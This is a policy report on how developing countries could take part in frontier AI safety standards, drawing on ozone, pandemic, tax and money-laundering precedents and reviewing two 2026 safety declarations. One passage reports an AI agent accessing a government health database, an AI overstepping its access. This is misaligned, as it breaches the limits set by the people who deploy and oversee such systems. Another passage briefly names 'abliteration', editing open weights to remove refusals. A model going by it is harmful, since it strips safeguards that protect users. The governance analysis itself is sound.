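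China and India did not join at first, because they expected demand for refrigerators to grow and did not want to buy expensive substitutes. In 1990 governments agreed to create a fund that pays "agreed incremental costs". If a factory's new production line costs $5 million and one using the old chemical would have cost $4 million, the fund covers the extra million. The first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which they did.

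The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund has an executive committee of seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones, and votes need a majority in each group. Donors have paid in more than $4 billion since 1991 and agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The protocol, which every UN member has joined, has ended about 99% of the use of the substances it originally set out to control. Its ban on trading these substances with non-members gave countries another reason to join besides the money.

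Developing countries argued that the budgets were too small and that donors defined incremental costs too narrowly. Indian firms complained that foreign owners of patents on the substitutes asked too high a price or refused to sell. Developing countries did secure an acknowledgement in the protocol that their ability to comply depends on the promised money and technology arriving. A frontier AI standard could copy this protection by, for example, requiring a poor country to start reporting incidents only once it has the funds to run a reporting office.

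In the ozone negotiations, China and India could bargain hard because their future factories might have undone everyone else's cuts. Only China has comparable power in frontier AI today. Ozone diplomats also had a clear substitute to pay for, and scientists could detect cheating by sampling the air, which would not reveal a secret training run. In 2018, for example, scientists detected banned emissions that they later traced largely to eastern China.

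### Viruses for vaccines

Indonesia stopped sending most of its bird flu samples to the World Health Organization's laboratories around the start of 2007. It had learned that a foreign company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to afford. The dispute led to the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of 2011. The framework is not a treaty, but contracts with companies make parts of it binding.

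Under a WHO framework, countries share flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. The companies that use the WHO's laboratory network pay a combined $28 million a year, about half of what the network cost to run when governments agreed the framework. Vaccine makers also sign contracts promising the WHO part of their output in a pandemic, and the WHO has secured roughly a tenth of future production this way. No flu pandemic has occurred since, so nobody knows whether governments would let the doses leave their countries.

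Covid gave developing countries reason to doubt the framework. It covers only influenza, rich countries bought most of the early Covid vaccines, and fewer than one African in ten was fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. Many developing countries also want the rules to cover genetic sequences, since a company can now design a vaccine from a computer file without asking for a sample.

The WHO's Pandemic Agreement, adopted in May 2025, is supposed to go further. During a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO access to 20% of their production of vaccines, treatments and tests, at least half of it as a donation. Governments left the details to an annex, and the agreement cannot open for signature until the annex is agreed. The United States, which had already announced its withdrawal from the WHO, did not take part.

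This is probably the most useful of the three precedents, because poorer countries had something that the companies needed. Data on AI incidents is a partial equivalent, but a developer already sees most of what happens on its own servers, so a government that withheld data about ChatGPT would withhold little. It would have more to offer on open-weight models, which run where the developer cannot see them, and on what happened after a user received an answer, such as whether a patient took the wrong medicine.

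### What developing countries could offer

Recognition of the standard may be worth the most to developers. If African governments accepted one set of test results, a company would avoid dozens of separate national checks. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) records a similar argument from the perspective of developing countries, that mutual recognition cuts the cost of compliance and keeps them from being locked in to one set of rules. A government could recognise only results that a regional centre had helped to produce, which would give developers a reason to include the centre in testing.

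Market access gives more leverage, though only a few countries have a large enough market to use it. India or Brazil could bar ministries from buying models that do not meet the standard, and the lost sales would matter to a developer. Togo alone could not have the same effect, and blocking a popular model would mostly hurt its own people. Small countries would have more influence if they bought together.

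Incident data would help everyone who has to keep frontier models safe. The Center on International Cooperation reports that in September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia hosts no major frontier developer, yet its government had information that every other government would want. A similar incident could happen in Ghana, but it would be noticed only if someone there had the training to detect it. The United States and China, the two main countries developing frontier AI, have also made a narrow deal on AI incidents, so they evidently see some value in such data.

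Minerals such as DR Congo's cobalt are better suited to winning investment, or perhaps a training centre, than to influencing a safety test.

A General Assembly vote in favour of a standard cannot bind a developer, but it would make the standard harder to dismiss as a club's private rules. Donors should be careful about paying for that support. A government that endorses a standard because a grant depends on it has not had a fair say, and it may stop cooperating when the grant ends. It would be safer to fund testing centres whether or not their host governments endorse the standard, and to attach conditions only where they are needed, such as for the secure handling of confidential results.

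Developing countries have almost no frontier training to give up, but they could also promise not to host developers trying to escape the standard. Most of them would lose nothing today by doing so. The promise would be worth more from countries with cheap energy, large data centres or a wish to attract AI companies, such as the United Arab Emirates or Argentina, and its value would grow as training gets cheaper. It is the nearest equivalent to the promise that non-nuclear states made in 1970, and governments could reasonably ask for benefits in return even before they are able to break it.

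## Whether rules drafted by a few states can be accepted by many

A government that promised not to host developers relocating to avoid a standard would be helping to enforce rules that other governments had probably written. Supporters of a small founding group don't consider this a serious obstacle, because they expect outsiders to join once the rules exist. International rules on corporate tax and money laundering are a test of that expectation, since they began in small groups and now reach most of the world.

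### The argument for starting small

Adan, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, sets out the case for starting with a small group of states: few states host frontier developers, a small group agrees faster, and others join later. Her examples of rules that spread this way are the EU's data protection law and the global minimum tax on companies.

The small number of host states is a good reason for a small group to draft the rules, but it does not justify the current group, which excludes China. The United States and China could cover most of the risk by themselves, under rules written without EU input.

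The argument about speed is stronger. The G7 agreed on its code of conduct about five months after launching the Hiroshima process in May 2023. UN members took 11 months after the Global Digital Compact just to settle the terms of the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

Most of the argument depends on the expectation that other states will join later, and Adan thinks they are less likely to join if the founders exclude them at the start.

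### The case for including developing countries early

Adan argues that countries that take part from the beginning are more likely to stay committed, and that they can object before the drafters settle on features that make joining difficult. She cites two agreements that faltered after leaving most countries out, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. These examples are weaker evidence than she suggests, because opposition in rich countries hurt both agreements more than exclusion did. Talks on the investment agreement collapsed in 1998 after France withdrew, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests in European cities. Exclusion may still have made both agreements harder to defend.

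Adan's warning about rival coalitions has held up better. In 2023 she pointed to a planned BRICS study group on AI as a sign that China would court the countries that the West left out. China has since set up its own AI cooperation organisation. Adan also argues that developing countries have expertise to offer, for example from labelling the data that developers use, and that it is wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that affect it.

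Podar, Baffour and other young campaigners from the advocacy network Encode make a similar case in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*. They warn that companies could move to countries with weak AI rules, much as rich countries shipped toxic waste to poorer ones in the 1980s and 1990s until governments agreed a treaty on it. Frontier developers are harder to move than waste, because they need power, chips and engineers that few developing countries can supply. Preventing such moves therefore requires the agreement of perhaps a dozen governments, including the United Arab Emirates, rather than all 118 that the Advisory Body found missing.

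Podar and colleagues add that countries will dismiss rules as neo-colonial if they had no part in making them. Their example is the UN's 2018 migration compact, which several governments abandoned. But that compact was open to every UN member, and the governments that pulled out included the United States, Australia and Hungary. It is better evidence that rich countries can withdraw even from an inclusive process.

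Their argument from local knowledge is more persuasive. The mobile payment service M-PESA lifted about 194,000 Kenyan households, or 2% of all households in the country, out of poverty, but it also exposed people to new kinds of fraud. Kenyan regulators have dealt with those frauds for years, so their experience would be useful to anyone writing a test of whether a frontier model will help a scammer, though they have no special knowledge of biological weapons.

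### The global minimum tax

Under the global minimum tax, large multinational companies should pay at least 15% on their profits in every country where they operate. If a company makes $100 million in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another $10 million, leaving aside some deductions. The low-tax country can collect that money through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, another government, usually that of the company's home country, may collect it.

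This design gives outsiders a strong reason to follow the rules. If a country ignores the minimum, the company's tax bill does not stay low, because a foreign government collects the tax instead.

The OECD, which has 38 members, none of them African, drafted the tax with the support of the G20. Other countries take part through a body called the Inclusive Framework, on terms that the UN Secretary-General criticised in a report on tax cooperation (United Nations, 2023). To join, they must commit to four minimum standards that the earlier members wrote, and they then pay an annual fee (€21,500 in 2022). The Framework decides by consensus and counts a country that raises no objection as having agreed, so a country with too few tax staff to read a proposal could be counted as approving it.

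Even so, membership grew quickly. South Centre (2021), a think tank of developing countries, records that 130 of the Framework's 139 members backed the plan in July 2021 and 136 did that October. Kenya and Nigeria did not back it. By July 2023 the Framework had 143 members, including 126 of the UN's 193 states.

#### What African tax officials wanted

The African Tax Administration Forum (ATAF), which represents the continent's tax authorities, welcomed the deal in July 2021. But it had asked for a minimum rate of at least 20%, according to its *130 Inclusive Framework countries and jurisdictions join a new two-pillar plan* (2021). It had also wanted the country where a company earns its money to have the first claim on any extra tax. Many rich countries, which stood to gain from giving the first claim to the company's home country, strongly opposed this.

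ATAF was also dissatisfied with the part of the plan that would move some taxing rights over the biggest companies to the countries where their customers live. The formula applies to profits above 10% of sales, and members agreed in July 2021 to reallocate between 20% and 30% of those profits. A company with sales of $100 billion and profits of $25 billion has $15 billion above the threshold, so $3 billion to $4.5 billion would be reallocated. ATAF thought anything below 35%, or $5.25 billion in this example, would give African countries too little.

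But African officials did change the text. They got simpler rules for sharing out profits, and no member would be excluded from its share. *Africa Steps Up to Reshape International Tax Rules*, from the Canada-based think tank IISD, also credits them with securing a rule that lets a developing country tax certain payments, such as royalties, when they go to a country that barely taxes them. The minimum tax is therefore a poor example of complete exclusion, because developing countries took part in the negotiations and won some points, though they lost on the rate and on who collects first.

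They may not gain much money either. South Centre's *Revenue Effects of the Global Minimum Corporate Tax Rate for African Economies* (2022) used data on 28 African economies from 2000 to 2020 to compare tax revenue above and below an effective rate of 15%. Revenue was higher above that rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. A modest gain would be hard to detect with so few countries, and the data predate the minimum tax. The result is a reason to doubt promises of large gains, but it does not show that there will be none.

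#### The move to the UN

In late 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the African states, proposed that the UN begin its own discussions on tax cooperation, and the General Assembly agreed by consensus. Two years later the Assembly launched negotiations on a tax convention. Many governments that had joined the OECD's framework were now helping to build an alternative to it.

The negotiators met in February 2025 and spent most of four days arguing about how to vote, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–6 February 2025* (2025). The American delegation said it would oppose the outcome and walked out. France, speaking also for Britain and three other countries, proposed that the committee take all its decisions by consensus. Ghana replied that this would keep developing countries at the edge of decision-making. The proposal lost by 98 votes to 42, with ten abstentions. Negotiators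 will still try for consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can adopt one of the convention's protocols.

The 98 states made up 70% of those voting for or against, so a similar coalition could adopt a protocol without its opponents' votes, but it could not make them ratify it. South Korea and Switzerland, among others, warned that rules adopted this way would lack support or split the tax system, and Japan dissociated itself from the decision.

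Negotiators discussed the first full draft of the UN tax convention in August 2026, and the final text is due at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) reports that OECD countries wanted the convention to recognise existing arrangements for exchanging tax information. Kenya objected that many UN members were absent when other states wrote those rules. More than a hundred countries had joined the arrangements, so years of membership had not settled the complaint about who wrote them.

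#### The American exemption

The United States helped design the minimum tax under President Biden, but President Trump rejected the deal on his first day back in office. According to Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax*, the new administration demanded an exemption for American companies early in 2025. Republicans in Congress drafted a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rules to American firms, and dropped it once the G7 agreed in outline to an exemption that June.

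The rest of the Inclusive Framework accepted the exemption in January 2026. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Secures Agreement to Exempt U.S.-Headquartered Companies from Biden Global Tax Plan* called the agreement, reached with more than 145 countries, a "historic victory" for American sovereignty. The FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns against tax avoidance, explains that the exemption covers only the two backstop taxes that other countries use to collect what a low-tax country leaves untaxed. American companies still owe a domestic top-up tax wherever a government has introduced one. Other countries can apply for the same treatment in 2027 and 2028, but the criteria match existing American policy, and so far only the United States qualifies.

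ATAF (2026) responded that African governments should introduce domestic top-up taxes so that they do not lose revenue to other countries. It feared that generous treatment of some tax incentives would undermine the purpose of the minimum tax. In a speech published by the African Union, ATAF also questioned how long the 15% floor would last. *UN tax convention advances toward zero draft* (Agata, 2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice Network, contrasted the "closed-door" OECD deal with the open talks at the UN.

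The United States left the UN talks, where developing countries had a majority, and obtained an exemption from the OECD tax, which it had helped to write. A small founding group may agree on rules faster, but this case gives no reason to think that its most powerful member will be bound by them.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with the European Commission and eight other rich countries. It has about 40 members today, but its standards apply across a global network that FATF (2026) puts at more than 200 jurisdictions, most of which belong only to one of its regional bodies. The members adopt the standards by consensus. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, notes that poorer countries that are not members take part through the regional bodies,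 as observers or in public consultations.

Two public lists account for much of the near-universal adherence. The grey list names countries with serious weaknesses that have promised to fix them, and the black list names those that have not cooperated. Foreign banks may charge a greylisted country's customers more, check their payments for longer or stop dealing with its banks, even though greylisting does not legally restrict any payment. This gives finance ministers an urgent reason to get their country off the list, whatever they think of the people who drew it up.

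#### Harm to poorer countries

Researchers have disagreed about how much greylisting costs. The cost is hard to measure because the FATF lists countries that already have weak controls, which may themselves put off investors. Banks may also react during the long evaluation, before the FATF publishes anything.

Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, tried to separate these effects in two ways. They compared financial flows just before and just after the FATF published its decisions. They also estimated the average change over the surrounding quarters, using machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for. Inflows through banks and capital markets fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $40 billion, that is $130 million to $260 million less each quarter. Most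 of the fall was in emerging and developing economies. After a country left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

Several older studies found little or no effect, though many relied on annual figures that could hide a sudden drop. One that used monthly data on bank messages found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments. Morris, Howell and de Koker (2024), in *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting*, thought their results should give "some comfort" to people worried about unintended harm, but left open what caused the changes they saw and how individual countries fared. The newer study has the better method for isolating the effect of listing, but it does not examine whether greylisting reduces money laundering, so it cannot show whether the benefits justified the economic cost.

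A government's hurry to leave the list can also cause harm. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, from the British security think tank RUSI, draws on interviews in Nigeria and with people from six other countries that had been listed. Under pressure to show progress, regulators and banks may become overcautious, which raises costs and shuts out customers who lack identity documents. Those customers then use cash, which is harder to trace, so the crackdown can partly defeat its own purpose. RUSI acknowledges that nobody has consistent figures on how many people lose access this way.

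#### Changes to the listing rules

The FATF changed its criteria for putting countries under active review in October 2024. It now gives priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries and countries with financial sectors worth more than $10 billion. It will not normally review the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it may give those it does review two years to make progress first. FATF (2024) expected the changes to halve the number of low-capacity countries on its lists in the next round of evaluations.

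This substantial concession came 35 years after the FATF began, and it addresses the burden without giving most countries a vote. Otudor and Bagheri (2023) argue in *Legitimacy of power exercised by FATF under international law* that the restricted membership looks discriminatory and could make countries less willing to comply. In *FATF Must Break Western 'Oligarchy,' UK Policy Center Warns*, Couvée reports that another RUSI paper described a growing "legitimacy deficit" that could lead countries of the Global South to walk out. No walkout has happened, and one would be expensive for any country that depends on foreign banks.

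### Compliance and acceptance

A state can comply with a rule without accepting it. It accepts the rule only if it considers the rule rightly made and would still follow it under less pressure. The minimum tax and the FATF's standards have spread widely, but a membership list cannot show how many members accept them.

Some countries comply mainly on paper. African governments have passed laws that match the wording of the FATF's standards, partly to avoid being shut out of the financial system, but lack the courts and regulators to apply them. The Secretary-General's tax report describes a similar problem with one set of OECD rules against cross-border tax avoidance, which more than 30 developed countries adopted but only one or two developing countries did. The rules required tax officials to know how other countries treated the same transaction, which many could not find out. Lack of acceptance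 and lack of capacity can look the same from outside, so drafters may offer training to a government whose actual objection is that it had no vote on the rules.

The distinction matters more for some parts of a frontier standard than for others. If the EU requires a test before a model can enter its market, the test works whether or not Nigeria approves of it. The minimum tax also works without every country's approval, because another country can collect the tax that a reluctant one does not.

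Incident reporting is harder to compel than testing. A government could open an office, appoint a director and report nothing, and other governments would have trouble telling whether it was withholding reports or had no incidents to report. They also couldn't easily force it to share what it knew about a safeguard that failed in Hausa. The founding group can therefore pressure other countries into adopting its tests, but it will need willing partners to learn what happens after a model is released.

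### Research on what makes international bodies legitimate

In a survey experiment published in 2019, the political scientists Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg studied why people accept international organisations. They described economic, security and climate organisations with different qualities to people in four countries in different parts of the world. Both how an organisation made decisions and what it achieved affected how legitimate people thought it was. A wider range of qualities mattered for economic organisations than for climate organisations.

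The experiment supports the view that input and output legitimacy both matter, and that drafters cannot safely rely on good results alone. But its participants were members of the public reacting to short descriptions of organisations, and diplomats with experience of negotiating may weigh the two kinds of legitimacy differently.

In 2022 the same three researchers and Soetkin Verhaegen compared the views of leaders and citizens in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States. They asked about confidence in six organisations, including the UN, the International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization. In four of the five countries, leaders had more confidence in these organisations than the public did. A government could therefore sign a frontier standard that its citizens would accept less readily than its leaders do.

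Neither study was about AI. Public opinion about a frontier AI standard might depend more on feelings about the companies involved, or on trust in technical experts, since few people will ever read a test for biological risks.

The consultation behind the Secretary-General's tax report gives more direct, though less rigorous, evidence of what officials think. It drew on more than 80 written submissions from governments and others. Respondents stressed a right to take part without preconditions, a real chance to influence the agenda, clear rules for decisions and enough time to consult at home. The report concluded that even a consensus process should require a country to agree actively before a decision binds it. The governments and groups that responded were probably unhappier with the OECD than average, but their demands fit what African delegates later voted for.

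### What would make later joiners more willing

The two cases suggest four conditions that would help turn compliance into acceptance. Neither set of rules has met all of them.

| Condition | Global minimum tax | Money-laundering standards |
|---|---|---|
| A vote on changes | Consensus, with silence counted as agreement | Members decide, and most countries are not members |
| Time to adapt | Many developing countries put off reviews of how they resolve tax disputes | Up to two years for some of the least developed countries, since 2024 |
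| Visible gains | Some new taxing rights, but no proven rise in African revenue | Leaving the grey list, with only part of the lost money returning |
| The same rules for the powerful | American companies exempt from the backstop taxes | Some members have been greylisted, but no G7 country |

The ozone treaty came closer, with its shared vote, its delay and its fund. One success and two partial successes cannot prove that these conditions cause acceptance. But African officials' reactions to the minimum tax support the idea, because the officials praised the parts they had changed and kept contesting the points they had lost.

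A vote would be the hardest condition to design for frontier AI. If each state had one vote, countries without frontier developers could adopt rules that the United States and China would ignore. If every decision needed consensus, one objector could block an urgent new test. The drafters could instead require two majorities for any change, one among all participating states and one among those that host frontier developers. Later joiners could then block changes but not impose them on the states whose companies would have to obey them. With so few host states, however, the United States or China could still block almost anything. Later joiners should also be able to reopen the original text, perhaps at a fixed review after three years. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as countries that had to accept the OECD's standards before they could discuss them.

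Only governments should get time to adapt, because they may need a year or two to set up a reporting office. A delay for developers would create the gap that the standard was supposed to close.

A country that joins has to receive visible benefits. A lower risk of a pandemic is a large benefit, but it is hard to see, and countries that did not join would benefit too. A minister could more easily point to test results in a national language or early warning of a software flaw.

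Applying the rules equally to powerful countries may matter most, and the global minimum tax is a discouraging precedent. More than 145 countries granted the United States an exemption after it threatened their investors, though they could still collect some tax from American companies operating within their borders. A frontier standard that exempted American developers would leave out many of the most capable models, and other countries would have little reason to accept it. The FATF has a better record, since it put South Africa and Türkiye on its grey list while they were members. But it never listed the United States, which a 2016 evaluation faulted for letting companies hide their owners. That failing alone may not have met the criteria for listing, but governments such as Nigeria's or Kenya's could reasonably question who chose those criteria.

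## How the 2026 frontier safety texts answer developing countries

Finland and Norway launched the first of the two main frontier safety texts of autumn 2026, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, on 21 September. The second, the Paris Call for AI safety and security, came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The United States signed neither. Both are political statements without legal force, but anyone drafting a minimum standard would probably borrow from them, and both contain phrases about countries that build no frontier models.

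### What the Call for Control asks for

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is less than a page long, and its signatories address companies, governments and the UN's members in turn.

The signatories say companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders with enough access to assess the risks. They say governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also say UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. They want stronger oversight "without widening the gap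 between countries in access to the benefits of AI".

The Call uses the word "mandatory" in its request to companies, but no company can make testing mandatory for its competitors. Only lawmakers can do that, and the signatories do not ask governments to pass a law. In *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, a report for the Norwegian broadcaster NRK, Eriksen (2026) quotes Morten Goodwin, a professor, as saying that the appeal had no real power.

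Developing countries have more to gain from the request to the UN. The Advisory Body decided in 2024 not to recommend an agency, but two years later 20 governments wanted the UN's members to consider one. An institution in which every state had a seat would give Barbados much of what it wants. However, the governments asked members only to "explore" the idea. President Alexander Stubb was firmer in a press release, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), which urged UN members to take action so that such bodies would exist.

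In the same release, Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said the most advanced models should develop only as fast as people can keep control of them. The Call sets no limit on the speed of development, which probably made it easier for governments still waiting for AI's gains to sign.

### What the Paris Call commits its signatories to

Both companies and governments signed the Paris Call, which is longer and more detailed. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains three main commitments.

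The first is to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with a focus on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test methods, benchmarks and results. They also recognise that the international network of testing institutes, which Kenya belongs to, can help make evaluation "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions".

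Under the second commitment, signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and will build in ways to shut the models down. Policy makers recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

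The third commitment covers early warning. Governments and companies would share timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and governments would offer whistleblowers confidential channels.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the French safety group CeSIA's complaint that the declaration lacks teeth, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. So where no national authority has set a limit, a developer could disclose a dangerous capability, release the model anyway and still keep its promise.

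In the Paris Call, the developers' promise to build in a shutdown covers only operations within their control. It leaves out open-weight models that other people have downloaded, so a university in Nairobi could keep running its copy. The developers acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a technique for editing a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, but they want to address it while preserving the benefits of open-weight development. On this point, the Paris Call is better for countries without frontier developers than a general duty to recall models would be.

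The wording on outside evaluation is less helpful to developing countries. Developers will support independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". The British government's testing institute already has arrangements with several developers, but an African task force, which has yet to be set up, has none. By contrast, the Call for Control states that evaluators should have sufficient access, whoever they are.

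The companies' promise to comply with standards that national authorities have "recognized" could be useful to a small state. Sierra Leone, which signed, does not need to write its own frontier standard. Its government could recognise somebody else's, perhaps with an extra test in Krio, the country's most widely spoken language, and then ask the companies that signed to keep their promise, although it could not fine those that didn't.

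The signatories also say that they are building on the G7's Hiroshima process, the Seoul company pledges, the G7 meeting in Evian, the Security Council's September meeting and the Call for Control. They leave out the Global Dialogue, the Scientific Panel and the New Delhi summit. The list is not meant to be complete, but developing countries had a larger part in these three than in any of the items it includes.

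### Which demands have a clause

The table sets the main demands of developing countries, and of the researchers and campaigners who speak for them, against the two texts.

| Demand | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| A say in the rules | UN members should explore a new institution | Nothing for states outside the group |
| Capacity to test models | Expertise and trusted evaluation in every region | A public repository of test methods and results |
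| Access to models | Oversight should not widen the gap | AI "widely available to all" as a shared interest |
| A share of the benefits | Only the phrase about the gap | Nothing |
| Technology transfer | Nothing | Nothing |
| Money | Nothing | Nothing |
| Tests in local languages | Nothing | Nothing |
| Redress for harm | Nothing | Laws should settle responsibility for large-scale damage |

The two texts answer the demand for testing capacity best. The Call for Control says governments should "ensure" that every region has trusted evaluation, which is stronger language than it uses about the UN institution. Nobody has said who will pay for it. If a regional centre cost $7 million a year, as estimated earlier, the 15 high-income countries that signed the Call could fund one for about $470,000 each, or five for about $2.3 million each. The lack of a pledge probably has more to do with priorities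 than cost.

A public repository would be free to use, and testers in Dhaka could learn from methods already tried in London. This is the closest thing to benefit sharing in the Paris Call. The repository's value will depend on what the signatories consider sensitive. Results on cyberattacks and biological weapons are the hardest for a small institute to produce itself, and developers have the most reason to withhold them. The signatories have not set a date for opening the repository or said who will run it.

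The language on access is even weaker. A promise not to widen a gap doesn't require anyone to narrow it, and nobody has said how to measure the gap or who would check whether it had grown. If a developer restricted a model to vetted partners in ten rich countries after a worrying test, the signatories of the Call for Control could cite the promise to the company, but they have no procedure for hearing a complaint from Pakistan. Drafters of a minimum standard could turn the promise into a rule by requiring a developer that restricts a model to publish its reasons and open the same vetting process to applicants from any country.

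The clause on cross-border damage comes closest to meeting the demand of civil-society coalitions in Geneva for an end to corporate impunity. It covers only large-scale damage, so it would not help a patient harmed by following a bad translation. The signatories also present it partly as a way to give AI companies legal certainty. Even so, it is the only provision in either text under which a country harmed by a foreign model could expect legal help.

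Neither the safety promises nor the promises to developing countries carry penalties, and a European campaigner for strict testing has almost as much to complain about as a Kenyan official who wants a laboratory. But the Paris Call uses stronger verbs for safety than for access. Developers "commit" to disclosure and shutdown mechanisms, and governments "commit" to protecting whistleblowers, while both only "recognize" that a network could make evaluation accessible to other regions.

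The Paris Call does not answer the content claim. Its list of dangers is narrower than the EU code's because it leaves out large-scale manipulation, one of the few frontier dangers that African researchers also put near the top. Incident sharing would cover cyber and control incidents and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". On a generous reading, that last phrase could include a safeguard that fails in Hausa, but hardly a health tool that misleads patients one at a time.

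### Who signed

The Finnish president's office lists 22 leaders under the Call for Control, from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which may be why Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission a day later in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil-society groups. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI. The Canadian copy also lacks the word "verification" in a passage where the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include it, so Canada probably posted an earlier draft.

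The next table uses the Finnish list for the Call for Control and the Dutch list for the Paris Call. The income groups are the World Bank's July 2025 groups, when Türkiye was close to the high-income threshold.

| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 11 | 5 |
| Asia, including the Middle East and Türkiye | 5 | 2 |
| Africa | 2 | 1 |
| North America | 1 | 1 |
| Oceania | 1 | 0 |
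| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 | 0 |
| High income | 15 | 8 |
| Upper-middle income | 4 | 0 |
| Lower-middle income | 1 | 0 |
| Low income | 0 | 1 |
| All states | 20 | 9 |

Five states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed both texts, so 24 states signed at least one. Six of the 24 belong to the 134-member Group of 77, and three of those six (Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are rich. No government from Latin America, the Caribbean or South Asia signed either text. Both remain open to new signatures.

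The three African signatures deserve some weight. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control at its launch, so both governments must have seen the text before it was published. Most developing countries did not see the Bletchley Declaration in advance. The signatures do not show that either government changed the text. The clause about every region having trusted evaluation seems like something Kenya would have wanted, but Norway could just as easily have added it to attract Kenya. South Africa's signature also suggests that a government can support a safety text while demanding a stake in the rules, as its foreign minister did three days later.

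Sierra Leone had joined none of the seven initiatives in the Advisory Body's count, so its signature widens participation slightly. It appears only on the later list, which could mean that it endorsed a finished text, or equally that it took part on the day but needed more time for approval at home.

#### Whether frontier-holding states wrote these texts

Developing countries' frequent complaint that the powers that own the technology also write the texts is mostly wrong for these two. Neither the United States nor China signed, and Finland and Norway, which started the Call for Control, host no leading frontier developer. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* made France's absence from the Call its headline, and Britain and Japan were also absent. All three signed in Paris seven weeks later.

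A narrower version of the complaint still holds. Three-quarters of the states behind the Call for Control are rich, as are eight of the nine behind the Paris Call. Most of them depend on American models, much as Kenya does. Norway and Kenya could both lose access to a model because of an order from Washington, but Norway's government can start an international text, whereas Kenya's is usually invited to join one.

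Frontier developers also had a formal place in Paris that most governments did not. Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and six smaller firms signed. All nine are based in Europe or North America, and none is from a developing country. Their signatures are useful because these companies would have to run the tests, and they partly make up for the missing signature of the US government. But a company that signs a text has usually read the drafts closely, and one would expect its lawyers to ask for phrases such as "where appropriate" and "consistent with existing practices". Google and Meta did not sign, so the Paris Call has large gaps even among American developers.

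### The American position

The American government opposes global rules for AI. President Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, both said so at the UN in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, according to Stanciuc, but the United States did not sign.

The United States does cooperate on AI when the purpose is growth or competition with China. In June it signed a pro-growth statement with 34 other countries. In November it agreed with eight partners to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord*, which cites the Financial Times. Since July 2025 it has also promoted exports of complete packages of American chips, models and software. It has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents, so it objects more to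 universal rules and institutions than to safety agreements in general.

For a developing country, this amounts to an offer of access without a say. A government that can pay may get good technology quickly, without having to sit on committees or copy a safety framework. The June order against Anthropic's models showed the weakness of the offer, because paying customers abroad had no forum to object. American policy also makes it hard for anyone else to promise reliable access. Even if Norway sincerely wants the gap between countries to stay where it is, it cannot stop the US Commerce Department from widening it.

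American developers still have to obey EU and Californian law, but developing countries have no vote on those laws. A UN institution like the one the Call for Control describes would give them a vote, but it is the kind of institution the US government likes least.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and offered to share Chinese experience and products, particularly with the Global South. Pakistan had joined the organization by the time its foreign minister gave the Security Council much the same warning 14 months later.

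The organisation was launched at the World AI Conference in July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement. Ten of them, about a third, are African, compared with a tenth of the states behind the Call for Control and a ninth of those behind the Paris Call. The European-led texts are statements that leaders can sign without doing anything further, whereas the Chinese initiative creates a standing body that countries can join, fund and complain to.

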